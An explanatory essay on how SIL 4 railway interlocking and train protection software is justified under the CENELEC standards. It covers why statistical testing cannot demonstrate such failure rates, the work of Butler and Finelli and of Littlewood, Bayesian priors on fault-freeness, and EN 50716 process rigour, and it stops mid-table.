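# How SIL 4 railway signalling software is justified without statistical testing, and what that implies for learned components

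## Signalling software, dangerous failures and SIL 4

Railway signalling is the equipment and operating rules that govern when a train may move, how far and how fast. A train at speed can need more than a kilometre to stop and cannot steer around obstacles, so signalling has to keep the track clear well beyond the distance the driver can see. Mechanical levers and electrical relays did this for generations. Computers began to take over in the 1980s, and their software now has to meet safety integrity level 4 (SIL 4), the highest grade in the European railway standards. SIL 4 corresponds to a tolerable rate of less than one dangerous failure per hundred million hours.

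Nobody demonstrates such a rate for the software before it enters service, because a test long enough to do so would outlast the equipment. Railways instead accept the software based on how its engineers worked, the checks that the computer runs on itself or against a second computer, and, for some systems, a mathematical proof that the program meets its specification.

### One junction, two routes

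Two lines, one from the north and one from the south, merge into a single line that runs east. They meet at a set of points, the movable rails that connect one line or the other to the track beyond. Each approach has a signal. The two routes conflict because they share the points and the track beyond them. If both signals show green at once, two trains can collide on the points.

An interlocking prevents this by controlling routes, points and signals together. When the signaller requests the north route, the interlocking first checks its tables for a conflicting route already in force. It then checks the track detectors to make sure no vehicle is on the points or the section beyond. If both checks pass, it moves the points and waits for a sensor to confirm that the rails have moved fully and locked. The north signal turns green only after that confirmation. While the north route is in force,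 a request for the south route has no effect, and the south signal stays red until the first train has cleared the points.

Suppliers usually use the same program for these checks at every site they equip. Each site has its own application data, the tables that describe its layout, routes and conflicts. A mistake in either the program or the data can turn both signals green.

A signal cannot stop a train, so train protection equipment on the train and the track enforces speed and stopping limits when the driver does not. Suppose the driver on the south line overlooks the red signal. The onboard computer uses the distance to the stopping point to calculate the highest speed from which the train can still stop in time, and applies the emergency brake if the train exceeds it. CENELEC, the European Committee for Electrotechnical Standardization, writes the safety standards for these systems.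 Its *EN 50126-2:2017* includes a worked example of a nearly identical case, in which a train passes a signal at danger and enters another train's route because the driver braked late or not at all, and equipment that triggers the emergency brake can prevent a collision.

Both systems have a simple safe state, meaning a condition that continues to preserve safety. For the interlocking it is red signals, and for train protection it is a braked train. An aircraft in flight has no comparable state. Wherever they can, signalling engineers arrange the equipment so that faults such as a broken wire or a dead power supply lead to this state. Most failures therefore only delay trains, although a long stoppage has its own risks because staff then have to authorise trains by word of mouth. The failures that matter here are the dangerous ones, called wrong-side failures, in which a signal shows green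 when it should be red or the brake stays off when it should come on.

However, the safe state helps only if something triggers it. If a program computes a wrong answer without any sign of error, nothing triggers a shutdown.

### Random and systematic failures

The 2018 edition of EN 50129, the standard for electronic signalling systems, gives some everyday words narrow meanings (NEN, 2018). A hazard is a condition that could lead to an accident. Two green signals at the junction are a hazard even when no train is near. A failure is an event, the loss of the ability to perform as required. A fault is a state, an abnormal condition that could lead to an error in the system, and it can remain in the equipment for years before it causes a failure.

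There are at least two ways both signals could turn green. In the first, a transistor in the circuit that drives the south signal breaks down and keeps the lamp lit. The transistor was sound when it left the factory, but heat, voltage and age wore it out. This is a random failure. Nobody can predict exactly when it will happen, but the industry has records of how often such parts fail and in what ways, so engineers can estimate its probability.

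In the second, the engineer who prepared the application data left the pair north/south out of the conflict table. Nothing in the computer has broken, and it reads the table correctly, finds no conflict and clears both signals. This is a systematic failure, caused by a mistake in specification, design, code or data, or in later work such as installation and maintenance. It recurs whenever the two requests overlap, and a new computer of the same type would do the same. Hardware can have both kinds of failure, but software does not wear out and has only systematic ones. CENELEC's *NEK EN 50716:2023* (2023), the Norwegian edition of the software standard, accordingly treats every software fault as systematic.

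The distinction between random and systematic failures is less sharp than it looks. In the 2019 paper *Does SIL Live up to Expectations?*, Roger Short, an honorary fellow of the Institution of Railway Signal Engineers, argued that random component failures also have physical causes, and that anyone who knew a component's exact circumstances could predict its failure. He added that an undiscovered design fault looks to the operator just like a random breakdown. For Short, the real difference is how far anyone can predict the probability of failure.

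A software fault causes failures in service as often as its triggering condition occurs. If the two requests at the junction overlap once a year, the junction fails once a year. Engineers can't work out that rate beforehand, because they would have to know which faults are still in the program, and if they knew that they would remove them.

### The standards and their dates

Three main standards apply to railway signalling. EN 50126, published in two parts in 2017 and amended in 2024, covers how a railway and its suppliers identify hazards, set tolerable rates for them and demonstrate the safety of a whole system. EN 50129 applies this to electronic signalling equipment and specifies the content of the safety case, the documented argument and evidence that a system is safe enough. EN 50716 covers the software. Together they are the railway version of IEC 61508, the general standard for safety-related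 electronics across industries.

Two of the three are new. According to the Slovak printing of EN 50129, CENELEC's *STN EN 50129* (2026), the committee approved the current edition on 20 April 2026 and published it in May. National bodies have until 31 May 2029 to withdraw conflicting standards, so the 2018 edition remains in use alongside it for a while. The main changes concern cybersecurity, software tools, tests during early operation, electrical insulation and the treatment of functions below SIL 1. They do not include the SIL table, so the 2018 text is still a fair guide to the rules at issue here.

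EN 50716, approved in October 2023, replaced both EN 50128, the software standard that signalling suppliers had followed since 2001, and a separate standard for software on trains. CENELEC's deadline for national bodies to withdraw EN 50128, 30 October 2026, has passed. EN 50128 will still be relevant for a long time, because much of the software now in service dates from its period or earlier and EN 50716 is not retrospective. The new standard applies in full only to new developments and major modifications. For minor changes, only its maintenance clause applies.

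### From a tolerable rate to a SIL

Safety integrity is the ability of a system to carry out its safety functions under stated conditions and for a stated time. The safety integrity level (SIL) grades this ability from 1 to 4. The grade depends on a numerical target, which comes from the railway because EN 50129 does not prescribe one for any particular hazard.

The body that operates the railway or its tracks first identifies the hazards and sets a tolerable hazard rate (THR) for each, which is the highest frequency per hour it will accept. To set this rate, it may estimate the risk explicitly, or compare with existing systems and established rules of technology. The supplier then works out which functions of the equipment guard against the hazard and divides the rate among them. Each function's share is its tolerable functional failure rate (TFFR). If only one function guards against the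 hazard, its TFFR equals the THR. The TFFR determines the SIL, according to the table in NEN's edition of EN 50129. The last column below converts the rates into years for one function running continuously.

| SIL | Tolerable rate of dangerous failure, per hour and function | One dangerous failure in |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10⁻⁹ up to 10⁻⁸ | 11,400 to 114,000 years |
| 3 | 10⁻⁸ up to 10⁻⁷ | 1,140 to 11,400 years |
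| 2 | 10⁻⁷ up to 10⁻⁶ | 114 to 1,140 years |
| 1 | 10⁻⁶ up to 10⁻⁵ | 11 to 114 years |

These long periods apply to a single function. A network with a thousand interlockings, each with one such function at 10⁻⁸ per hour, would have a dangerous failure about every eleven years on average.

SIL 4 is the highest level. If a function needs a rate below 10⁻⁹, the supplier has to split it into independent functions that share the target, or apply the SIL 4 measures and add further technical or operational protection. A function with a tolerable rate above 10⁻⁵ falls into Basic Integrity, a class with lighter requirements.

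### What goes into the sum

The supplier must then show that the equipment meets its TFFR. EN 50129 treats the TFFR as a target for both random and systematic failures, but in the passage of EN 50126 that Short quotes, "only random failures are considered" when the supplier checks the equipment against it. EN 50126 leaves systematic failures out of the calculation and requires them to be "controlled" through the process and the qualitative measures for the SIL. Under EN 50129, once the supplier has followed those measures, systematic failures "need not to be reconsidered".

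The junction's budget is an example, with invented figures of a plausible size. The function is to show green only for a route that is clear, locked and free of conflict, and the target is 10⁻⁹ dangerous failures per hour.

| What can go wrong | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|
| Track detector reports an occupied section as clear | 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Sensor reports the wrong position of the points | 1 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
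| Computer hardware issues a wrong command | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Signal circuit shows green without a command | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Mistake in the program | no figure |
| Mistake in the application data | no figure |
| **Sum** | **9 × 10⁻¹⁰** |

Any one of these failures is enough to put a green signal in front of a train, so their rates add to give the total, which is just under the target.

The third line needs a word of explanation, because no ordinary computer comes near such a figure alone. The interlocking uses two. Both carry out the same calculation, and the signal turns green only if they agree. Suppose that each has a dangerous hardware failure once in 100,000 hours. The pair becomes dangerous only if the second computer fails before the equipment has detected the first failure and forced the safe state. For this arrangement NEN's edition gives the approximation

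rate of the pair ≈ 2 × (rate of one computer)² × (time to detect the failure and force the safe state).

With one hour for detection and reaction, this comes to 2 × (10⁻⁵)² × 1, or 2 × 10⁻¹⁰. The result depends heavily on the detection and reaction time. In the standard's example, two units that each fail once in 10,000 hours reach 2 × 10⁻⁸ when detection and reaction take an hour. When they take a thousand hours, the figure is about 10⁻⁵, only ten times lower than for one unit alone.

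The formula also assumes that the two computers do not fail together from a common cause. This is reasonable for worn-out transistors, provided that the designers have separated power supplies, wiring and so on. It is false for software if both computers run the same program. In the case of the engineer who forgot the pair north/south, both computers read the same incomplete table and reach the same wrong result, so the comparison detects no fault and the signals turn green. The sum in the budget would still be 9 × 10⁻¹⁰ even if this happened every week.

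EN 50129 takes this into account. It does not require two identical channels to be independent with respect to systematic errors, but the software in each channel must then satisfy the full SIL 4. Train protection may not catch the mistake either. It guards against the driver's errors, but in many systems it gets the state of the track from the interlocking and would pass the wrong permission on to the train. EN 50129 treats this case as a chain and sums the rates of the two functions.

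Under the standards, the two lines without a figure mean that the software's contribution is unknown and dealt with by other means, not that it is practically zero. CENELEC keeps software out of the sum on the grounds that no one can quantify systematic failures, and the introduction to EN 50716 says that there is no known way to prove a safety program of any real complexity free of faults. EN 50129 does allow an actual zero for components whose physical properties rule out a dangerous failure, but the supplier has to justify it for each component, and software has no such justification. Because a blank has the same effect on the sum as a zero, a reader who sees only the total of 9 × 10⁻¹⁰ will take it for the failure rate of the interlocking, although it covers only the hardware.

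To achieve SIL 4, a supplier must both meet the rate and follow the prescribed process. Giving no figure for the software is also easy to defend, because an invented figure would be less honest than none. But the railway set its tolerable rate for the hazard, whatever the cause, and a collision caused by software is just as severe as any other. As Short points out, if systematic failures in practice occur much more often than the TFFR, the railway does not get the safety it specified. Users may therefore reasonably expect the real rate, software included, to match the table.

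### An expert opinion

The table puts a rate and a set of methods on the same row. According to Short, the link between them was "an expert opinion" when the SIL concept came to the railways. The groups that wrote the standards held this opinion, and the industry endorsed it when the drafts went out for comment. It drew on wider work on system safety and on good practice that signalling engineers had built up before the standards existed. But there was far too little experience with such systems to establish the link as a fact, and no accepted method of calculating it. Three decades after the first computer interlockings, Short tried to check the link against service records but did not reach a definitive conclusion.

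There is also a tension in the opinion, because EN 50716 requires the same techniques for level 3 as for level 4, although the tolerable rates differ by a factor of ten. The list of software techniques therefore cannot explain the difference between the two rows of the table.

Learned components, which are software whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules that engineers wrote, have made the matter more pressing. A railway example is a camera-based detector for people or vehicles on the track. When such a detector overlooks a person, the failure is systematic, since no part has worn out, and under the rule it would add nothing to the sum. Protection against such failures would then depend entirely on the qualitative measures, which the experts devised for conventional programs. CENELEC is not planning new measures for the moment. *EN 50716:2023/prA1:2026* (2026),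 its draft amendment that was open for public comment from April to June 2026, is meant to clear up misunderstandings about machine learning without changing the standard's basic requirements.

The opinion therefore has to support more than was intended. Was it justified for the software known at the time, and does any of that justification extend to software that nobody wrote line by line?

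## Why testing cannot show a SIL 4 failure rate

The most direct way to fill in the two missing figures in the junction's budget would be to run the interlocking for a long time and count its dangerous failures. This could work for software in principle, because software faults cause failures in service at some average rate, as worn transistors do. At SIL 4, however, the count would take too long.

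### How long a clean test has to last

Suppose the program causes dangerous failures at a constant average rate of r per hour, and failures in any hour are independent of those in earlier hours. The probability of t hours without a dangerous failure is then e^(−rt).

A program exactly at the SIL 4 limit of 10⁻⁸ gets through a year (8,766 hours) with a probability of 99.99%. A program a thousand times worse still gets through with a probability of about 92%, so a clean year hardly tells the two apart. The test has to go on until a program that is too dangerous would probably have failed. If L is the highest rate the railway accepts and C is the confidence it asks for, a program at L should have a chance of no more than 1 − C of passing:

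e^(−Lt) = 1 − C, and therefore t = −ln(1 − C) / L

The numerator is about 3.0 at 95% confidence and about 4.6 at 99%. *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) gives the resulting hours for each limit. The last column converts them into years of continuous running on one unit.

| Limit per hour | Failure-free hours for 95% | Failure-free hours for 99% | Years on one unit for 99% |
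|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ (SIL 1) | 3 × 10⁵ | 4.6 × 10⁵ | 53 |
| 10⁻⁶ (SIL 2) | 3 × 10⁶ | 4.6 × 10⁶ | 525 |
| 10⁻⁷ (SIL 3) | 3 × 10⁷ | 4.6 × 10⁷ | 5,250 |
| 10⁻⁸ (SIL 4) | 3 × 10⁸ | 4.6 × 10⁸ | 52,500 |

These figures are for the lenient end of each level. Supporting 10⁻⁹, the strict end of SIL 4, would take ten times as long. The hours also assume no dangerous failures. If one occurs and the engineers leave the program unchanged, they need 4.7 × 10⁸ hours instead of 3 × 10⁸ for the same 95% confidence. That 95% means that a program with a failure rate at or above the limit would pass the test at most one time in twenty, not that a program that passes has a 95% chance of meeting the limit.

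Annex D in part 7 of IEC 61508, the general standard behind the railway ones, uses the same statistics as the formula above to work out how much operating experience a claim needs. BSI's *BS IEC 61508-7:2000* (2000) lists the annex as informative, so nobody has to follow it, and the annex's title limits it to software that already exists. Ladkin and Littlewood wrote their paper to replace the annex because they found it sparse and in places misleading about when the statistics apply.

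IEC 61508 has a second scale for equipment that acts only on demand, such as a reactor shutdown system. On that scale, the SIL 4 limit is one failure in 10,000 demands, which 46,000 demands without a failure support at 99% confidence. A test that size is large but feasible. *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* (Littlewood, 2000) reports that engineers ran one on the primary protection system of Sizewell B, a nuclear power station in England. Testing can therefore support a SIL 4 claim for a reactor shutdown system, but it falls far short for a railway interlocking, which works continuously, because the railway table contains only rates per hour.

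### Butler and Finelli's argument

The best-known statement of the problem comes from aviation. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli of NASA's Langley Research Center start from the failure probability aircraft need, which is 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁹ for a flight of one to ten hours.

Butler and Finelli next assume that a program's surroundings supply its inputs at random, so a program with a fault fails at random moments. If each input has the same small probability p of causing a failure and the program processes K inputs per hour, the probability of at least one failure in t hours is 1 − (1 − p)^(Kt). This is almost exactly 1 − e^(−Kpt), the formula above with r = Kp. They assume a constant p because it is the easiest case. If p changed during a flight, testers would have to estimate it separately for each moment and would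 need even more time.

They then treat the program as a black box, so that the tester sees only whether it has failed. The tester runs a number of identical units and stops after a chosen number of failures. The expected duration is

mean time to failure × number of failures ÷ number of units.

For a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ in a ten-hour flight, the mean time to failure is 10¹⁰ hours. The first failure takes 1.14 million years on average with one unit, 114,000 years with ten, and 114 years with 10,000. In one of Butler and Finelli's examples, a test that stops at the first failure also passes a system ten times worse than required more than half the time. Reducing that error rate to about 1% requires waiting for three failures, which takes 342 years with 10,000 units. Butler and Finelli add that fault-tolerant computers cost so much that testers can rarely run more than ten.

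Their target of 10⁻¹⁰ per hour is a hundred times stricter than the lenient end of SIL 4, which is 10⁻⁸ per hour. Even at 10⁻⁸, ten units would need more than 1,100 years to reach an expected first failure. Ten thousand interlockings could accumulate 4.6 × 10⁸ hours in a little over five years, but a supplier has to justify the software before the first unit controls real trains, so hours in service come too late for that decision.

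Running tests faster than real time appears to make the test duration practical, particularly for an interlocking. Butler and Finelli calculate that a system with one input per day, tested at a tenth of a second per input, would need only 1.3 years of testing to meet their target instead of 1.14 million years. Suppose the junction gets ten route requests an hour (an invented figure). The SIL 4 limit is then one dangerous failure in a billion requests, and 4.6 billion correct responses would support it with 99% confidence. At a tenth of a second each, one simulator would need just under 15 years, and a hundred simulators would need less than two months.

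The calculation works only if a request is the whole input. An interlocking receives a continuous stream of detector reports, point positions and messages. Their order and timing matter, and the computer stores part of what came before. Butler and Finelli also point out that the tester must check whether each answer was correct, which often takes longer than running the program. Making the tests realistic is harder still. A fault that matters at a failure rate of 10⁻⁸ per hour may appear only in a coincidence that happens once in ten thousand years, such as a detector flickering at the instant a technician restarts a neighbouring computer. A simulator can produce that coincidence at the right frequency only if its builders already know the frequency.

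### Why debugging does not shorten the wait

When a program fails, testers usually remove the fault and continue testing, and the intervals between failures grow. Reliability-growth models fit a curve to these intervals and extend it to predict the failure rate of the final version. Because this method uses the whole history of the project, one might hope that it needs far less testing.

Butler and Finelli checked this with data from an earlier NASA experiment on six programs. In one program, the probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 as the experimenters removed the first six faults, roughly in a straight line on a logarithmic scale. Butler and Finelli generously assumed that this line continues all the way down. For a program with ten inputs per second, their target corresponds to 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵ failures per input, which the line reaches after 23 faults are removed. At its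 predicted rate, the 23rd fault would take 340,000 years to appear in testing. Across the six programs, the last fault would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years. Even for a slow system with one input per minute, tested a thousand times faster than real time, it would take 19 to 66 years.

The general reason, according to Littlewood, is that faults differ enormously in how often they cause failures, and those that cause failures most often tend to show up first. As debugging goes on, each remaining fault takes longer to find, and removing it improves the program less. In failure data from a command and control system, the mean time to the next failure was 289 seconds after 6,380 seconds of testing and 1,054 seconds after 74,364 seconds. More than eleven times as much testing had increased the mean time to the next failure less than fourfold.

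In IBM data that Littlewood reproduces from a 1984 paper by Edward Adams, about a third of the faults in each of nine large software products would each cause a failure only about once in 5,000 years of running, or roughly 2.3 × 10⁻⁸ times per hour. If one such fault led to a dangerous failure in an interlocking, it would exceed the SIL 4 limit on its own. IBM's products were not signalling software, and their developers worked to other standards. Still, the data show that software can contain many such faults, and no realistic test would find a particular one.

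A further objection to growth models is more serious for safety because it applies however modest the target is. A repair can introduce a new fault, and nothing in the earlier history limits how bad that fault can be. Littlewood therefore recommends that assessors treat a repaired program as a new one and count only the failure-free time since the last change. Under this rule, correcting one line resets the count to zero, even if the program has run for ten million hours without failure.

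After a one-line change, an engineer may be able to show that the changed line cannot affect the logic that clears a signal, and CENELEC makes such an impact analysis mandatory at SIL 3 and SIL 4. The confidence then comes from the analysis, and the hours run before the change count only as far as the analysis is right. The generic program may also have run for years at other sites, but the junction's conflict table is new on the day it goes live and has no operating hours.

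### Hours that count and "proven in use"

Suppliers sometimes ask the assessor to accept their software's long operating record in place of a test, an argument usually called "proven in use". Ladkin, who has sat on standards committees, had heard from assessors that many developers simply want to put in their numbers and read off a SIL. In one typical case in the paper, a client wants to run SIL 3 software on an existing operating system and has logs of about 10⁸ hours without a failure of the relevant function. That is more than twice the hours the table above requires, but Ladkin and Littlewood consider the claim unjustified in almost any practical case.

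Their first reason is that past and future inputs must have the same distribution. They require the distributions to be "identical", whereas Littlewood's earlier paper asked for test cases that are statistically representative of service. In their example, a particular combination of inputs switches the software into a maintenance mode. Maintainers know the combination, but an engineer who reuses the software may not, and the old records contain no case of it. If the combination occasionally occurs in the new application, the software stops performing its safety function each time, even though the two sets of inputs match in every other respect.

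Taken literally, "identical" would rule out any inference from the past, since no two railways have the same traffic. How much the difference matters depends on the failure rate being claimed. If conditions in service differ from those of the test in a fraction ε of the hours, the failure probability per hour can be higher than in the test by as much as ε. A mismatch in one hour out of a million is harmless for a claim of one failure in a thousand hours, but it can make the true rate a hundred times worse than a claimed rate of 10⁻⁸ per hour. Nobody can establish that two railways match to within one hour in a hundred million, so the strict wording is about right for SIL 4, even if it is too strict for lower levels.

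Someone must also have noticed every failure. This is hard to ensure at the junction, because two green signals are a dangerous failure even when no train is near. If they last for twenty seconds on a quiet night, the signaller may see nothing odd and the log may record two normal commands. Littlewood and Ladkin also warn that one failure can mask another. An interlocking might clear a conflicting route while a broken lamp keeps the signal dark, and the technicians would report only the lamp.

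The hours must also be independent trials, meaning that the program starts each one afresh, with nothing left over that could influence the result. Ladkin and Littlewood think that the only plausible trial for an operating system is an entire run from start-up to shutdown, with everything it receives in between treated as a single enormous input. Two runs will practically never have the same input, so the record of past runs covers a tiny part of what could happen. Even a restart may not clear everything left over from the previous run. The Linux kernel deliberately leaves some memory uncleared at start-up because its random-number generator uses the contents as a seed.

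Testers can count each task as a trial if the program returns to a defined initial state afterwards, and they can count each cycle of a program that works in cycles. An interlocking might qualify if it returned to the same idle state whenever no route was in force, but its supplier would have to show that no other state carried over from one trial to the next.

Finally, the result must depend only on the recorded inputs. Developers once assured assessors that their software did not depend on GPS signals. The assessors switched on a GPS jammer, and the software soon stopped working properly. A record collected only where GPS reception was good would not have revealed this dependence.

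Ladkin and Littlewood still see a place for statistics in software assessment. They hold that software inherits a reliability requirement from the function it serves, and that suppliers should routinely demonstrate that the software meets it, although they know of very few cases in which anyone has done so adequately. This is hard to reconcile with railway practice, which gives software no reliability figure. Their position seems reasonable at lower levels, where the required hours are achievable and small mismatches matter less, but at SIL 4 their own conditions make it nearly impossible to follow.

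The tests that signalling suppliers carry out cannot show a SIL 4 failure rate either, because they are designed to find faults. Under EN 50716, testers choose inputs at the edges of permitted ranges, pick one representative from each class of similar inputs, and measure how much of the code they have exercised. These methods find faults well because they concentrate on the places where programmers make mistakes, but that also means the tests do not resemble a normal day on the railway, so nobody can calculate a failure rate from the results. Littlewood makes the same point about the intensive tests behind the original approval of the Sizewell software.

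EN 50716's verification techniques do not include probabilistic testing, which uses randomly drawn inputs that resemble those in service. The annex describes the techniques in roughly alphabetical order, and entry D.41, between "performance requirements" and "process simulation", is blank. An entry on probabilistic testing would fall there, so CENELEC probably removed one that was in an earlier standard.

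### Starting from a belief about the program

The calculations so far have assumed that the assessor knows nothing about the software except how long it has run. Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini showed in 1993 that, on this assumption, a program that has run for t hours without a failure has only an even chance of surviving another t hours. Littlewood repeats the result in the later paper.

The result follows from a simple model in which every failure rate is equally plausible before testing. Failure-free hours make high rates less plausible, and after t of them the probability of surviving T more is t / (t + T), which is one half when T = t. A program that has run for ten years without failure has a one in eleven chance of surviving another hundred. To expect no more than 10⁻⁸ failures in the next hour, the assessor needs 10⁸ failure-free hours.

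But assessors of signalling software do know more than that. They have read the specification, the reviews and the test reports, and may think it quite likely that the program is fault-free, meaning that it contains no mistake that could ever cause a dangerous failure in its intended use. Let p be the probability they give to this before the test. If the program does have faults, it fails at some unknown rate r. The probability that it survives T more hours after t clean ones is then

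[p + (1 − p) E(e^(−r(t+T)))] / [p + (1 − p) E(e^(−rt))]

where E stands for the average over the possible values of r. The denominator is the probability of passing the test so far, either because there are no faults or because the existing ones have not shown up. The numerator is the probability of also getting through the next T hours.

The numerator is at least p and the denominator at most 1, so the result is at least p, however long T is. An assessor who starts at p = 0.9 can therefore give the program at least a 0.9 probability of surviving its entire service life, whatever the rate r. By comparison, a thousand interlockings running for thirty years accumulate 2.6 × 10⁸ hours, and a program exactly at the SIL 4 limit would have only about a 7% chance of getting through them without a dangerous failure.

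For T = t, the worst case can be calculated exactly. With p = 0.9, it is that the program, if faulty, has a failure rate of about 0.72 / t. Such a program has a fair chance of passing the test and then of failing soon after it. In this worst case, the probability of running for another t without failure is 0.974, compared with one half for the assessor who knows nothing.

This does not yet establish a SIL 4 rate, because the SIL 4 limit applies to every hour, including the first. The remaining 10% could include a program that fails within a week. The last column of the next table therefore gives the number of clean hours after which the probability of a dangerous failure in the next hour is below 10⁻⁸, again in the worst case for r.

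| Belief p before the test | Chance of surviving as long again, at worst | Clean hours needed for 10⁻⁸ in the next hour, at worst |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.828 | 2.8 × 10⁷ (3,200 years) |
| 0.9 | 0.974 | 3.9 × 10⁶ (450 years) |
| 0.99 | 0.997 | 3.7 × 10⁵ (42 years) |
| 0.999 | 0.9997 | 3.7 × 10⁴ (4 years) |

With p = 0.99, ten test units could complete the required testing in a little over four years. Each step down the table requires fewer test hours but a stronger belief, and the last row relies almost entirely on that belief. The remaining tests must still use realistic inputs, detect every failure and run on an unchanged program. Strigini and Andrey Povyakalo have developed this approach, and Ladkin and Littlewood describe its predictions as more practical than those from operating history alone, while still conservative.

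### Where the belief could come from

One possible basis for a belief of 0.99 is the track record of the development process. By the formula at the beginning of this section, 300 earlier programs from the same process, none with a dangerous fault, would support a proportion of faulty programs below 1% at 95% confidence. But no supplier has 300 comparable SIL 4 programs, and nobody can certify that the earlier ones had no faults, only that they have not failed yet. Most programs with a fault of the rarest class in the IBM data would also have a clean record. Littlewood found surprisingly little data on how reliable the products of any given process are, and adds that such data would describe the average program, whereas the assessor has to judge a particular one.

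Another candidate is a proof that the program meets its specification, which gives a more specific reason to think that the program has no faults. Littlewood is cautious here too, because provers and their tools make mistakes, the specification may not express what the engineers needed, and a wrong proof gives no indication of how often the program will fail.

Littlewood's own proposal asks for less. It starts from an arrangement that is common in nuclear plants, in which a complex main system has a much simpler backup. Sizewell B's primary protection system had about 100,000 lines of code, and a hard-wired system stood behind it. Nobody would believe that the complex system is perfect, but engineers can test it. The backup may be simple enough for a reasonable claim that it is perfect. If the backup is perfect, the two together never fail. If it is not, Littlewood assumes the worst, namely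 that it fails on exactly the demands on which the main system fails. Then

P(both fail on a demand) = P(main system fails) × P(backup is not perfect),

provided that the two things on the right are independent of each other. With 10⁻⁴ for the main system and 10⁻² for the backup, the result is 10⁻⁶ per demand. To show that by direct testing would take 4.6 million demands without a failure.

The calculation assumes that the main system's failures are independent of whether the backup is perfect. Engineers cannot simply assume that two programs fail independently, since a demand that is difficult for one tends to be difficult for the other. Littlewood finds his own assumption more plausible because whether the backup is perfect was settled when its designers finished it, and does not vary from one demand to the next. He later developed the idea with the computer scientist John Rushby under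 the name "possible perfection". A common cause could still undermine the assumption, since designers who misunderstand the plant may build a main system that fails more often and a backup that is wrong in the same place.

Even here someone has to justify the 10⁻², in practice by expert judgement. At Sizewell the experts looked at the production process, the tests and an extensive analysis of the code. They decided that this evidence supported 10⁻³ but not the 10⁻⁴ that the plant's designers had originally asked for, and a review of the wider safety case found 10⁻³ sufficient. For Littlewood, the safety record of recent civil aircraft shows that engineers can make such judgements well, but the loss of the first Ariane 5 rocket shows that equally competent engineers can get them wrong. Littlewood also mentions a study of physicists who, individually and as a community, were too sure of their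 estimates of physical constants.

The railway standards do not require p or any other numerical measure of confidence in the software. *The Use of Formal Methods*, a book chapter on safety engineering, says that software requirements mostly cover how engineers develop a program, and hardly cover the finished product, partly because statistical assessment is impractical.

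## Process rigour under the railway standards

Since testing cannot establish the software's failure rate, railways rely mainly on how engineers develop it. For signalling, CENELEC prescribes the development process in EN 50716, and a supplier conforms by showing that it has met every requirement for the software's SIL. Assessors check conformity mainly by inspecting documents, with audits and witnessed tests where appropriate.

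### From requirements to maintenance

A requirements manager derives the software requirements specification from the hazards and SIL set at the system level and from the other system requirements. For the junction, the specification would contain a sentence such as "the software shall not clear a signal while a conflicting route is in force", and it must also state how the electronics behave when they fail. In the same phase, before any code exists, a tester writes the tests for the finished program, with inputs, expected outputs and pass criteria. This tends to expose vague requirements, because a tester cannot state a single expected output for an ambiguous requirement.

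A designer then splits the program into components and defines the interfaces between them, including what happens when a value is at or beyond the edge of its permitted range. Implementers write the code. Testers run each component alone, then the components together, then the program on its real hardware, and finally the complete program against the tests from the requirements phase. After each phase, a verifier checks that the results are complete, consistent and match the documents they are based on.

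The list of documents has 47 items, from the quality assurance plan to the assessment report, and is the same for SIL 1 as for SIL 4. Suppliers may merge documents. They may also work iteratively, as long as the final set matches what a single pass would have produced.

Traceability is mandatory at SIL 3 and SIL 4. The supplier has to link each requirement to the parts of the design that fulfil it, each part of the design to its code, and all of these to the tests and analyses that check them. If some code has no link to a requirement, the supplier must show that it does not affect safety. The forgotten maintenance mode that Ladkin and Littlewood worried about would show up as code with no such link.

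The rules still apply after delivery. The installed software has to identify its own version, and the supplier must be able to return to the previous release. Any change requires returning to an appropriate earlier phase and repeating every phase after it. The supplier decides whether a change is major or minor, but has to justify the decision to the validator and, from SIL 1 upwards, to the assessor.

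### Who may do what

CENELEC gives two reasons for separating the roles. People in different roles are less likely to share a misconception, and those who judge safety should not feel pressure from colleagues, superiors or commercial interests.

| Role | Task | Limits at SIL 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements manager, designer, implementer | Specify, design and code the software | One person may hold all three roles, but may neither supervise nor report to the validator |
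| Tester | Specifies and runs the tests | Has not specified, designed or coded the component under test |
| Verifier | Checks the results of each phase | Holds none of the three development roles |
| Validator | Judges whether the software meets its requirements and suits its use | Same as the verifier; is not the project or configuration manager and does not report to the project manager |
| Assessor | Judges conformity with the standard and fitness for purpose | Stands outside the project team and is organisationally independent of it |

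Nobody may release the software without the validator's authorisation, and the validator can demand further tests and audits. At SIL 1 and SIL 2, however, the validator may report to the project manager, who is also responsible for meeting the deadline.

The separation of roles has gaps. One person may write the requirements, the design and the code, so a misunderstanding of the signalling rules can pass through all three. The tester is someone else but works from the same specification, so any error in it will carry over into the expected results. Only the validator and the assessor have to compare the software with its intended use, and the assessor may work for the supplier if the position is organisationally independent.

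### Tools

A compiler can introduce a fault into a program whose source code is correct. CENELEC therefore sorts development tools into three classes according to the damage they can do. A T1 tool, such as a text editor, contributes nothing to the executable program. A T2 tool helps with testing or verification, so it can overlook a fault but cannot create one. A T3 tool, such as a compiler or a program that turns a track plan into application data, produces output that ends up in the running system.

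The supplier must identify possible failures of T2 and T3 tools and say how it avoids or handles them. For a T3 tool, the supplier also needs evidence that the output is correct or that any errors will be detected. For example, it can compare the results of two different tools, or use a second tool to reconstruct the input from the output. A supplier may use a compiler it does not trust if it tests and analyses the compiled code thoroughly enough and does not recompile afterwards.

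A documented history of successful use also counts, and qualitative evidence of it is enough. Ladkin and Littlewood would apply a much stricter test to operating records. A compiler that mistranslates one rare construction can have an excellent history until somebody uses that construction.

### Grades and approved combinations

EN 50716 gives each technique a grade for each SIL:

- **M** (mandatory): the supplier must use it.
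- **HR** (highly recommended): a supplier that leaves it out must record why, and what it uses instead.
- **R** (recommended): the technique can form part of a package.
- **NR** (not recommended): a supplier that uses it must justify the choice. For software architecture this grade covers, among others, programs that reconfigure themselves while running and machine learning.

A dash means that there is no recommendation either way.

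The CENELEC standards list approved combinations, which are sets of techniques that together satisfy a table. Without them, suppliers would have to argue over every highly recommended (HR) entry, and each project would negotiate its own standard. When a supplier picks an approved combination, the assessor must accept the choice as valid and checks only whether the supplier has applied it correctly. A supplier may justify a different set, but the assessor may then refuse it.

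For the junction's interlocking program, a supplier could choose as follows at SIL 4.

| Stage | An approved combination | Example at the junction |
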